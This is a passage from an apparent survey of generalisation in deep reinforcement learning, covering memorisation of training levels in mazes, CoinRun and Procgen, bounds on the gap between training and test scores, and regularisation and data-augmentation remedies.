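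Earlier safeguards were weaker. The best-known DQN evaluation began each episode with a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing, and some later work started episodes from points in a human player's game. Both change only the starting state and leave the rest of the episode deterministic, so methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect.

The result for DQN rules out a single memorised sequence of actions, but it does not show that the network would play a different level well, because sticky actions only push the agent slightly off its usual path through a game it was trained on.

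### Memorising mazes

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built a maze game with separate training and test levels. Each level contains two objects worth 1 point, two worth −1, and a key worth 0.1 that ends the episode. An agent that has not taken the key after 200 steps loses a point. The best possible total is 2.1, and an untrained agent usually scores below zero. The simplest version is an empty room of 9 by 9 cells with the objects scattered at random. Two harder versions measure 13 by 13 cells, one with scattered blocks and the other with walls that form tunnels.

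Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, using a method that learns a policy and a value function together, as PPO does. In a second experiment, they randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training levels but kept the normal rewards in the test levels. Each level's seed determined the flips, so a given level always had the same good and bad objects. When the chance of a flip is one half, an object's appearance carries no information about its value, so an agent can score well in training only by recognising the level from its layout and remembering which objects were good there.

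The table gives average rewards in the empty-room version for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Each figure is the average for the three agents, out of 20, with the highest training reward.

| Training levels | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, test | Random signs, training | Random signs, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
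| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, agents reached a perfect training score on all four training sets, so the training score cannot be used to tell the agent that plays new mazes perfectly from the one that fails in them. With random signs, the networks memorised which objects were good and bad in 1,000 levels almost without error. At 10,000 levels they began to run out of capacity, but still scored far above chance.

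The same kind of network therefore either generalises or memorises, depending on the training levels. In an intermediate case, where each sign had a 20% chance of flipping, agents trained on 100 levels scored 2.1 in training and 0.9 on test levels, while agents trained on 10,000 levels scored 1.6 and 1.5. The network probably learned every exception in the smaller set but relied on the rule that held in most levels when trained on the larger one.

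The type of network also mattered. Zhang and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the image, with fully connected ones, which have separate weights for every position. Both had perfect or nearly perfect scores on the 1,000 normal levels they trained on, but on new levels the convolutional networks scored 2.0 and the fully connected ones 1.6. In the normal game, a diamond is worth the same wherever it lies, and shared filters build in that assumption. When the signs were random, the assumption was false, so the convolutional networks had no clear advantage on new levels.

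Zhang and colleagues also tested the safeguards that Atari researchers relied on, first by using them during training to see whether they would prevent memorisation. Agents trained with sticky actions, random starting positions or both did slightly better on new levels, but in the empty room they could still fit randomly assigned rewards almost perfectly.

Then they trained agents without the safeguards and added the safeguards afterwards, on the training levels, to test whether this would expose memorisation. In the empty room, the safeguards did not expose it. Agents trained on only 10 levels kept high scores with sticky actions and with random starts, though they failed on new levels. In one version of sticky actions, the game executes the action the agent chose one step earlier. Even a stickiness of 0.99 lowered scores only a little in this version, because that action usually still makes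 sense one step later. In another version, where the same executed action can repeat for many steps, all the agents failed, including those that generalised well. No stickiness setting separated the agents that had memorised their levels from those that generalised.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that an agent trained on few levels learns a "soft" lookup table. The Brute has an entry only for an exact history, whereas a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the agent still acts sensibly when something knocks it a cell or two off its path. It has probably also visited those cells during training, because its actions were partly random. A larger disturbance can make the agent fail. In one tunnel maze, an agent trained on 10 levels collected the maximum reward from its usual starting point, but from a distant one it spent all 200 steps stuck in a corner and finished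 with a reward of −1.34.

Testing from random starts can also fail to detect memorisation. An agent trained on 1,000 levels with random reward signs found its way through a training maze from an unfamiliar starting point and picked up the right objects. It had learned to navigate, which carries over to new mazes, but it had also memorised which objects were good in each training level, which doesn't help in new ones. Changing the starting point tests only the navigation, so Zhang and colleagues recommend separate test levels even when the environment is already random.

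### Overfitting to the level generator

Test levels usually come from the same generator as the training levels, so testing on them cannot show whether a policy relies on patterns specific to that generator. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) investigated this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, using four arcade-style games that each came with five human-designed levels. They wrote a level generator for each game, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1.

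In a version of Zelda where the player has to find a key and leave through a door, one set of agents trained on a single human-designed level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On three of the other four human-designed levels, the same agents scored lower than an agent choosing actions at random.

Other agents trained on a new level in every episode. The generators can produce between about $10^8$ and $10^{24}$ different levels, depending on the difficulty, so these agents had practically no chance to memorise any. After 100 million steps at the highest difficulty, the Zelda agents averaged 4.38 out of 6.87 on unseen generated levels. On the human-designed levels, where the maximum is 8 or 10, their averages ranged from −0.29 to 2.49.

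The starkest result was in Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers. Agents trained only on the hardest generated levels learned nothing. Agents whose training levels became harder after each win and easier after each loss won 57% of unseen generated levels at the highest difficulty, but won no games on the five human-designed levels. Justesen and colleagues considered the highest difficulty comparable to that of the human-designed levels.

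Solarfox, a game about collecting gems while dodging bullets, showed the opposite result. An agent trained on its hardest generated levels reached 63% of the maximum score on new generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones. This comes from a single training run, but it suggests that transfer to human-designed levels depends on how closely the generated levels resemble them. In Frogs, the usual test on new generated levels would have shown that the policy generalises fairly well, but only to levels from that generator.

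### CoinRun

These studies left open how many levels an agent needs when training and test levels do come from the same generator. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to measure this. The only reward is a coin, which always lies at the end of the level. The player has to avoid pits, saws and moving enemies on the way, and any collision with an obstacle ends the episode.

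Cobbe and colleagues used eight training sets, from 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth condition in which practically every episode had a new level. They trained each agent with PPO for 256 million steps, which was enough for about two million different levels in the ninth condition. An agent with 100 levels would have played each one many thousands of times in the same number of steps. They repeated everything five times with fresh training sets, using both the shallow network from DQN, which has three convolutional layers, and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

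| Training levels | Shallow, training | Shallow, test | Deeper, training | Deeper, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

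Cobbe and colleagues found that the shallow network overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still overfitted somewhat with 16,000. With 4,000 levels, the deeper network's gap between training and test performance was less than two points. With only 100 levels, both networks solved two thirds of the new ones, so the deeper network helped only when the training set was large enough. Techniques from supervised learning, such as penalising large weights, also narrowed the gap when training on 500 levels.

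The number of levels needed depends on the task as well as the algorithm. Cobbe and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment, using the deeper network with an added memory, on mazes in which the agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it. With 4,000 training mazes, the agents solved 93% of the training mazes and 78% of new ones. With 16,000, they solved 99% and 87%, and the gap shrank to about one percentage point only at 64,000. An agent that can't see the whole maze has to explore and remember where it has been, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the type of memory they used generalises poorly.

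### Procgen

Three related games give only weak support for general conclusions. Cobbe and colleagues extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games, training PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They found that agents overfit strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and that closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

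Measuring the whole curve for every new method would take a lot of computing time, since one agent in one game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. The standard tests therefore use a single training set, of 500 levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one. Cobbe and colleagues set the figure of 500 near the point where generalisation begins to appear, so a large gap in the standard test is partly a result of the benchmark's design. With 50 times as many levels, most of the gaps would be small or absent.

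Cobbe and colleagues also used Procgen to test the older practice of training in a game whose levels always come in the same order. Each episode started at the first level, the agent moved on when it completed a level, and any failure ended the episode. Agents could in principle see an unlimited number of levels, but they rarely got past the twentieth. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, and their training curves looked like steady progress. Tests on levels in random order showed that they had "learned almost nothing about the underlying level distribution". Atari training is similar, because the agent has to play through the same opening every time to reach anything new.

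### Training scores that rise with more levels

In supervised learning, training scores usually fall as the training set grows, because there is more to fit. The shallow network's training score in CoinRun fell in this way, from 99% to 89%. But in many Procgen games, adding levels beyond a certain number raised both training and test scores.

The clearest numbers come from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant in which the player must collect several coins scattered over a large level. With 100 training levels, agents averaged 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 levels, the training score dropped to 10.4 and the test score rose to 8.9. Both scores then rose with more levels, reaching 15.2 at about 410,000.

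Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training score to an implicit curriculum, in which the agent generalises from easier training levels to harder ones. An agent that explores a hard level at random may never find the reward, so it has nothing to learn from. In an easy level it finds the reward by accident. If this teaches it a general skill, such as how to jump over a pit, it gets further in the hard levels and begins to find rewards there too. A large training set makes this more likely because it contains more easy levels and because memorising each level separately is no longer an effective strategy.

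An experiment with single training levels supports this explanation. For each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on only one hard level. Its average return was zero in all eight games after 200 million steps, although PPO makes good progress in the same games when the levels vary. However, they chose these levels because they were hard to explore, and they did not test the curriculum explanation by, for instance, removing the easy levels from a large training set.

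Training time also affects the scores. The CoinRun-Platforms agents trained for only two billion steps, which was too short for them to finish learning. With unlimited levels, the score took about six billion steps to level off, at around 20. Some of the rise therefore comes from agents learning faster on more varied levels, and it's unclear how much would remain if every agent trained until its score levelled off.

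### Larger networks

Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks did significantly better on new levels after training on 500 levels, even though they have more room for memorising. They doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in each convolutional layer of the IMPALA network, which multiplies the number of parameters by about 4 and 16. The only other change was a lower learning rate for the wider versions. The gain on new levels was fairly consistent across games, although it was much larger in some than in others. The larger networks also learned faster from unlimited levels. The shallow DQN network, which had worked on CoinRun, almost completely failed to learn the Procgen games at the hard setting.

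The experiments don't explain why size helps. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in their maze study, where larger convolutional networks memorised more and generalised at least as well. The larger networks scored 1.6 in training on 10,000 levels with random reward signs, against 1.2 for the smaller ones. With normal rewards, they scored slightly better on new levels after training on 100 levels (1.4 against 1.2) and equally well after training on 1,000 or 10,000. Extra capacity apparently does little harm when the levels follow a rule that the network can find.

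Making the network larger helps generalisation only to a limited extent. The CoinRun experiments found diminishing returns beyond a network with twice as many channels and five blocks of layers instead of three. In the mazes, no network generalised from 10 levels, whatever its size.

### What a small gap can hide

Most of these results describe how the gap shrinks as levels are added, but a small gap is not always a good sign. A random policy has no gap, and a policy early in training has a small one because it has hardly fitted the training levels yet.

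Keshari, whose study appeared in September 2026, trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games at the easy setting. After 8 million steps, the CoinRun agents scored 5.74 on training levels and 5.72 on new ones, a gap of 0.02. The standard agent that scored 9.4 and 8.6 after 25 million steps has a gap 40 times as large, yet it solves about 86% of new levels, compared with 57% for Keshari's. In the shooting game StarPilot, the gap grew from about zero at 8 million steps to 2.1 at 25 million, while the score on new levels improved from 18.4 to 27.9. (The longer runs also used more copies of the game in parallel, so training time was not the only difference.)

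More training levels can still raise the test score after the gap between training and test scores has almost closed. In CoinRun-Platforms, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on new ones. With unlimited training levels, the test score was 15.9, about 40% higher.

Keshari proposes to report, next to every gap, what a random policy scores on the same levels. The study also compares two ways of using a trained policy. The agent can sample its actions, so that an action with probability 0.3 comes up 30% of the time, or it can always take the most probable one. These are average scores on new levels after 8 million steps:

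| Game | Random policy | Trained policy, sampled actions | Trained policy, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds, the same trained network scores five times as much as random play when it samples its actions, but only half as much as random play when it always takes the most probable one. In Heist, each level is worth either 10 points or none, so the average score gives the share of levels solved. Sampling solves about 29% of new levels, random play 32%, and always taking the most probable action 5%. The difference between sampling and random play is within the margin of error. Always taking the most probable action is not worse in FruitBot, so no simple correction converts one kind of score to the other.

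Always taking the most probable action can do worse than acting at random if the policy still spreads its probability over many actions. Suppose an agent stands next to a wall and gives a slightly higher probability to walking into it than to any other move. Under the deterministic rule, it walks into the wall, sees the same image and repeats the move until time runs out. If it samples its actions instead, it soon gets away. Keshari considers such repetition plausible but did not isolate it as the cause. Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect in some games, so a sensible move can be passed over because its probability is split between them. However, adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing did not raise the scores in Miner or Heist, which counts against that explanation, at least as the main one.

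The way an agent chooses its actions also changes the gap between training and new levels. In Heist the gap was 1.54 when the agent sampled its actions and 0.71 when it took the most probable one. The smaller gap is between two low scores, 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on new ones, both well below random play. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven of them test on new levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents, although in nine this is a default that the test code does not set explicitly. Their published results are therefore comparable in this respect.

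Blind agents, which Cobbe and colleagues trained with the picture masked out, are a stricter baseline than random play. In CoinRun, a blind agent scores about 5, because running and jumping to the right often works. Keshari's CoinRun agents score 5.72, which is clearly better than random play at 3.28 but only a little better than a blind agent.

Keshari trained the agents for only eight million steps, about a third of the 25 million that Cobbe and colleagues recommend for the easy setting, and ran 16 copies of the game in parallel instead of the usual 64. On a scale where 0 is the blind agent's score and 1 is roughly the best achievable, the agents averaged only 0.19 on new levels. In Miner, the way actions are chosen had a large effect, which may well shrink with longer training, since sampling an action and taking the most probable one give the same result once a policy strongly prefers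 one action in each state. In Heist, though, the sampled policy still did no better than chance on new levels after 25 million steps, and always taking the most probable action scored only 0.92.

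## What can be guaranteed from a limited number of instances

The level-count experiments measured the gap between training and test scores for particular agents in particular games. A theorem can bound that gap in advance, given the number of training instances and some assumptions about the agent or the instances. The earliest results of this kind came from research on a different problem, how to choose a policy with as few simulator runs as possible.

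### Random seeds as a training sample

Someone with a simulator of a random process could look for the best policy in a given set by running each one many times and comparing the average returns, but the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of policies. Runs of one policy are little help in judging another, because the two soon choose different actions. In supervised learning, by contrast, a single labelled photograph can test every candidate classifier. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, showed how to reuse data in a similar way in reinforcement learning.

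Kearns and colleagues use trajectory trees as their data. The root of each tree is the starting state. For each possible action, a simulator draws one next state and one reward, then repeats this from each new state until the tree is deep enough that discounting makes later rewards negligible. A deterministic policy follows exactly one path through the tree, and the rewards along that path give its return, so the same trees can be used to evaluate any number of policies. They proved that the number of trees needed to evaluate all the policies accurately grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, however many states the process has. But a tree with two actions per state and a depth of 50 has more than $10^{15}$ nodes, although a program can save work by building only the branches it needs.

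Ng and Jordan, in *PEGASUS* (2000), avoided the trees by drawing the simulator's random numbers in advance. A scenario is a starting state together with a list of these numbers. Every policy is run on the same scenarios and scored by its average return over them. Training on a fixed set of game levels is much the same, since each level's seed fixes the random choices that produced it.

Ng and Jordan trained ten policies, on 30 scenarios each, to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away, then tested every policy on 50 new rides. No ride was longer than about 1.07 km, while earlier work on the same simulator had reported typical rides of about 7 km. Each policy had only 30 adjustable weights, applied to features that Ng and Jordan chose by hand.

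They also constructed a case where fixed scenarios fail. Every action leads to a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so every action has an expected reward of zero. There are infinitely many actions, and the simulator converts random numbers into outcomes differently for each one. For any finite list of random numbers, some action earns 1 every time and so gets a perfect score purely by luck.

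### A bound for a finite set of policies

If the number of policies is finite, a short argument limits how much luck can matter. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the $N$ training instances are independent draws from the distribution that also supplies the test instances. For one policy, chosen before the draw, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average return on the training instances differs from its true average by more than $\epsilon$:

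$$P(|\mathrm{Gap}| > \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$$

With $K$ policies, the chance that at least one of them has a gap this large is at most $K$ times as big. Setting $2Ke^{-2N\epsilon^2}$ equal to a small probability $d$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-d$, every one of the $K$ policies satisfies

$$|\mathrm{Gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/d)}{2N}}$$

The table gives the right-hand side for $d = 0.05$.

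| Number of policies $K$ | 200 instances | 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 65,536 | 0.19 | 0.027 |
| $2^{1000}$ | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| $2^{19{,}200{,}000}$ | 182 | 26 |

A program with 1,000 bits of adjustable settings can express $2^{1000}$ policies. With 200 instances, the bound on the gap for this set is 1.32, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1 when returns lie between 0 and 1. With 10,000 instances, the bound falls to 0.19, which is informative but still loose.

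The row for a single policy applies to testing on separate levels. A finished policy cannot depend on test levels that nobody used in training or in choosing between agents, so 200 of them are enough to measure its true average to within 0.1.

The assumptions hold fairly well when a generator makes the levels from random seeds. They fail if the test levels come from elsewhere, as when Justesen and colleagues moved agents from generated to human-designed levels. The argument does not depend on how the agent trained, for how many steps, or whether successive steps resembled each other. The bound also implies that the policy with the best training score is within twice the bound of the best policy in the set. It does not guarantee that the set contains a good policy, or that training will find it.

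### Why the bound is loose for neural networks

The last row of the table is for a network with 600,000 parameters of 32 bits each, which is small by current standards. The bound would drop below 1 only after about 6.7 million training instances, and below 0.1 only after about 665 million. Yet with 4,000 CoinRun levels, the deeper network's measured gap was less than two percentage points.

The bound is loose partly because the formula counts each parameter setting as a separate policy, even though many settings produce the same behaviour. A deeper problem is that the bound has to hold for every policy the network can represent, including those that memorise. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on mazes with random reward signs, and these agents could memorise 1,000 levels almost perfectly. For that kind of network and maze, no bound that covers every policy can be small at 1,000 levels.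 A useful bound has to depend on which policy the training produced.

One way to do this is to divide the failure probability $d$ unequally. Before looking at the training instances, choose a code that gives each policy a description in bits, with no description forming the start of another. A policy whose description has $C$ bits gets a share $2^{-C}$ of $d$, and these shares never add up to more than $d$. The same derivation then gives

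$$|\mathrm{Gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(2/d)}{2N}}$$

A policy that follows a short rule gets a tighter bound on its generalisation gap than one that stores a separate answer for each instance. But even with 10,000 instances, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 requires the policy's description to be at most about 280 bits long. With 200 instances, even a one-bit description is too long.

Language models have far more training instances. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) treats each prompt as an instance and obtains informative bounds for a model with four billion parameters. Its bound also includes a penalty based on description length, but the description covers only the change that training made to an existing model. A student model learned to imitate an ordinary trained model through a very small number of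 adjustable values, each rounded to one of five levels. The paper handles the randomness of generated text much as PEGASUS does, by drawing the random numbers beforehand.

Zhu and colleagues used between about 440,000 and 2.5 million prompts in each of four areas, including mathematics and programming. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. So at least part of the improvement must carry over to new prompts from the same source. However, the guarantee covers the compressed student, which kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's performance. When the same model was trained in a more usual way, the bounds were uninformative. The theorem also assumes that the original model did not depend on the training prompts, which would be false if its earlier training had included some of these questions.

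These bounds treat whole instances as the independent data points. The steps within an episode depend on one another, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies as one difficulty in applying such bounds to reinforcement learning. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) account for this dependence through the mixing time, the number of steps until a process's state is nearly independent of where it started. Their bounds are informative on simulated control tasks, but they apply to new episodes of the same decision process, which is a weaker kind of generalisation than performance on new instances.

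### How a finite set of levels rewards memorisation

A bound on the generalisation gap doesn't explain what an agent gains by treating training levels differently from new ones. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) defines an instance as a fixed function from a sequence of actions to the resulting states, observations and rewards. The same actions in the same instance always have the same result, even if the underlying game is random, so each instance is in effect a single tree of possible trajectories.

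Suppose a platform game creates its levels as the player moves, and puts a pit behind a high wall 30% of the time, regardless of what came earlier in the level. An agent trains on 200 of these levels. Only one starts with two enemies before the first platform, and that level has no pit behind the wall. In training, the chance of a pit is therefore zero whenever the agent has met two enemies at the start. What happens next now depends on the agent's history as well as its current state, so the Markov property no longer holds.

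With more levels, many start in the same way, and the share with a pit approaches 30% again. Bertran and colleagues prove that, averaged over all possible training sets, the transition probabilities equal those of the underlying game. The average return of a policy chosen in advance is also correct on average. But the agent picks its policy after seeing how it does on this particular set, and the best choice is to recognise the level and jump at full speed wherever the landing is known to be safe.

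Bertran and colleagues compare memorising the training levels to speed-running, in which players practise one level until they can finish it as fast as possible from memory. On the training set, the best policy that exploits such memorisation does at least as well as any policy that ignores which level it is in. On new levels, it does no better on average than the best policy for the underlying game, and may do much worse. Removing the agent's memory isn't a general solution, because in a partially observable game the agent needs its history to infer what it cannot see.

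They illustrate this with a slot machine that has several arms. Say there are ten, and the first pays out 60% of the time and the others 40%. The best general policy always pulls the first arm and earns 0.6 per pull. In a single recorded instance, every outcome is fixed, and on each pull there is a 99.6% chance that at least one arm pays, so an agent that has memorised the recording earns almost 1 per pull. On a new recording, the same choices earn about 0.43, because most of them are pulls of the worse arms.

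To limit the gap, they use mutual information, which measures how much knowing the policy would reveal about the levels it trained on. For returns between 0 and 1, their bound becomes

$$|\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Gap}]| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\,\mathrm{MI}(\text{training levels};\ \text{policy})}$$

The theorem that Bertran and colleagues rely on limits only the average signed gap over random draws of the training set. They state the bound for the average absolute gap, which can't be right, because a policy chosen in advance carries no information about the levels, yet its training score still varies by chance. With 200 levels, the bound guarantees an average gap below 0.1 only if the policy carries at most about 1.4 bits of information about the whole training set. Bertran and colleagues don't estimate this quantity for their agents, so the bound supports making policies depend less on their particular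 training levels but gives no figure for a particular network.

A test of the theory used CoinRun with 500 training levels. A standard agent solved 97% of the training levels and 75% of new ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels solved 91% of the same 500 levels and 91% of new ones. As the theory predicts, the standard agent did better on its training levels than an agent that generalises well. On training levels where the agents reached the coin, the standard agent also took 4.7 fewer steps on average, in episodes of about 45 to 50 steps. On new levels, the difference was only 1.5 steps.

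These results are consistent with speed-running, but the times varied widely between levels, and the standard agent had practised each of the 500 levels far more often. To discourage level-specific tricks, Bertran and colleagues then divided the training levels into ten groups and trained a separate policy for each on top of a shared network. The agent always acted on the average of the ten policies, so a trick that worked in only one group had less influence on its actions. This agent solved 82% of new levels, compared with 80% for the best of the other methods they tried with 500 levels. The difference is about as large as the uncertainty in each figure.

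### When similar instances help

The bounds so far assume only that training and test instances come from the same distribution. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on test performance that rises with the share of the instance family in the training set. But if a generator can make $10^8$ equally likely levels, 200 of them are only two millionths of the family. A guarantee based on so few instances has to rely on some resemblance between them and the rest.

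*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that if two tasks are a distance $x$ apart, every policy's return differs between them by at most $Lx$. The constant $L$ measures how sensitive returns are to changes in the task. If the agent's regret on each training task is at most $\varepsilon$, then on a new task at distance $x$ from the nearest training task,

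$$\text{regret} \le \varepsilon + 2Lx$$

The distance counts twice because moving to the new task can lower the agent's return by $Lx$ and raise the best achievable return by $Lx$. A larger model can reduce only $\varepsilon$, while additional training tasks can reduce $x$. The theorem also applies to tasks outside the training distribution. Its weakness is the assumption about $L$. In the two-door game, a policy that always goes left earns the full prize in one level and nothing in another that differs only in where the prize is. For that pair, $Lx$ must be at least as large as the prize, so the bound is useless. A small change to a maze can have the same effect, such as an extra wall that blocks the only path to the cheese.

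Smoothness is more plausible for physical quantities such as friction or mass. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) shows how to learn from a single training context in that setting. If the equations of motion are known, their derivatives predict how the next state and reward would change with slightly more friction. Each recorded step can then produce artificial steps for nearby contexts. For a fixed policy, the limit on the resulting error in the value function grows with the square of the distance from the training context, so halving the distance divides the limit by about four.

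The agent must observe the context and have access to these derivatives, which is realistic for some simulators but not for a game that shows only pixels. The theorem also holds only for a low discount factor. For example, if a small change in the state causes an equal change in the action, and a small change in either can cause an equal change in the next state, the discount factor must be below 0.5, whereas Procgen experiments usually use 0.999. Chapman and colleagues nevertheless report that, in simulations, the method generalised about as well as training on many random contexts.

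### When similarity is not enough

The simulation lemma, a classical result, bounds how much a policy's return can differ between two similar instances. Suppose rewards differ by at most $\xi_r$ at each step, transition probabilities differ by at most $\xi_t$ (in a standard measure of distance), and an episode has $H$ steps. If total returns lie between 0 and 1, any policy's return differs by at most $H(\xi_r + \xi_t)$. With 500 steps and identical transitions, the lemma guarantees a difference of at most 0.1 only if rewards match to within 0.0002 at every step.

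Malik and colleagues constructed a worst case in which similar instances share an optimal path, but finding it is intractable. This can happen once the differences between instances reach the order of $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The instances are trees with identical transitions and slightly different rewards. With two actions, 50 steps and a sufficiently detailed description of the states, finding a policy that does well across the family can take on the order of $10^{15}$ trial steps.

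Malik and colleagues let the learner draw as many instances as it likes without penalty, so a shortage of instances is not the cause. Because all the instances share the same transitions, a deterministic policy amounts to one sequence of 50 actions, and there are $2^{50}$ such sequences. By the finite-class bound, about 2,000 instances are enough to score every sequence to within 0.1, but the learner can't try every sequence. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar obstacle within a single decision process. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of state-action pairs that the candidate policies can reach at a single time step, whereas the finite-class bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

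Malik and colleagues' algorithm for the easier case, where one policy is close to optimal from every state, builds that policy one action at a time. At each step, it samples many instances, tries every action, and uses a separate solver to estimate how much return each instance could still yield from the next state. It then keeps the action with the highest average. This works because a single policy can achieve nearly all of those estimated returns at once. If the instances share an optimal policy only from the start, the average can be misleading, because an action may look good in every instance even though each requires a different continuation and no single one works in all of them.

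For 50 steps, two actions and an accuracy of 0.1, the algorithm's formula gives about two million sampled instances at each step, far fewer than $10^{15}$ but still far more than most experiments use. The rewards may differ by any amount, provided the shared policy exists, but the instances must have the same starting state and the same deterministic transitions. Procgen levels start from different states, and a robot's transitions can change with the floor it moves on. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting. They suggest that a representation could extend the algorithm to more problems, for instance by mapping the traffic signs of different countries to their meanings. An agent would usually have to learn such a representation, and their negative result implies that this, too, can be intractable in the worst case.

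## Regularisation, altered images and network design

In experiments with separate test levels, the problem looked like ordinary overfitting, which supervised learning already had several ways to reduce. From 2018 on, researchers tried these methods in reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues tested some of them on CoinRun with 500 training levels. Without these methods, the deeper network solved only 80% of new levels.

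Most of the remedies are forms of regularisation, which makes it harder for a network to fit details of particular training examples. An L2 penalty adds the squared size of the weights to the training loss, so a weight stays large only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. Dropout sets a random share of units to zero at each training step. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output using its average and spread over the current batch, which adds some noise because batches differ. Cobbe and colleagues also covered random rectangles of the image with random colours, a simple form of data augmentation.

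All four remedies raised the score on new levels. Dropout helped less than the L2 penalty, even though the dropout agents trained for twice as long. Combining the L2 penalty, batch normalisation and coloured patches did only slightly better than the best of the three alone, so Cobbe and colleagues suspect these remedies address similar causes of overfitting.

Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these. Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The two changes helped about equally, but these agents trained for twice as long as the L2 agents, which may explain part of the gain. Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining either change with the other remedies, and they expect less benefit in games that are already random.

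### Scoreboards and clouds

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) looked at which details agents were fitting. They trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where moving right earns reward, and used saliency maps to find the pixels that most affected the network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and background textures, all of which change as the player advances.

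An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training reward of 5,000. When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the shallow DQN network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with the IMPALA network. The scoreboard therefore did some harm to generalisation, but removing it raised the reward on new levels by only about 10%.

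They call this observational overfitting and model what the agent sees in level $c$ as

$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_c(s)\big)$$

Here $f(s)$ contains the features that mean the same in every level, such as the player and the monsters. The features in $g_c(s)$, such as the background, also depend on the state, but differently in each level. The function $h$ combines the two into one image.

A small example shows why training doesn't remove a policy's dependence on irrelevant inputs. Suppose the correct action is a number equal to the player's position $x$, and the screen also shows a clock $t$ that equals $x$ throughout the only training level. The policy $w_1 x + w_2 t$ is perfect there whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.5 each, because the two inputs are identical and gradient descent changes both weights equally. In a new level where the clock stays at zero,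 every action is half as large as it should be. Song and colleagues prove that a similar error remains in a one-step linear control problem.

An L2 penalty does not help in this example, since 0.5 and 0.5 are also the weights with the smallest sum of squares. A penalty on the clock's weight alone would work, but the designer would have to know that the clock is irrelevant. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares this difficulty to one in supervised learning, where many models can fit the same data but few capture the rule behind the data.

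### Random changes to the image

Data augmentation can supply such knowledge. A designer who knows that colour is irrelevant can change the colours at random during training so that they no longer predict reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes RAD, a method that trains an ordinary algorithm on altered images. The alterations tested included cropping, covering patches, changing colours, flipping and rotating.

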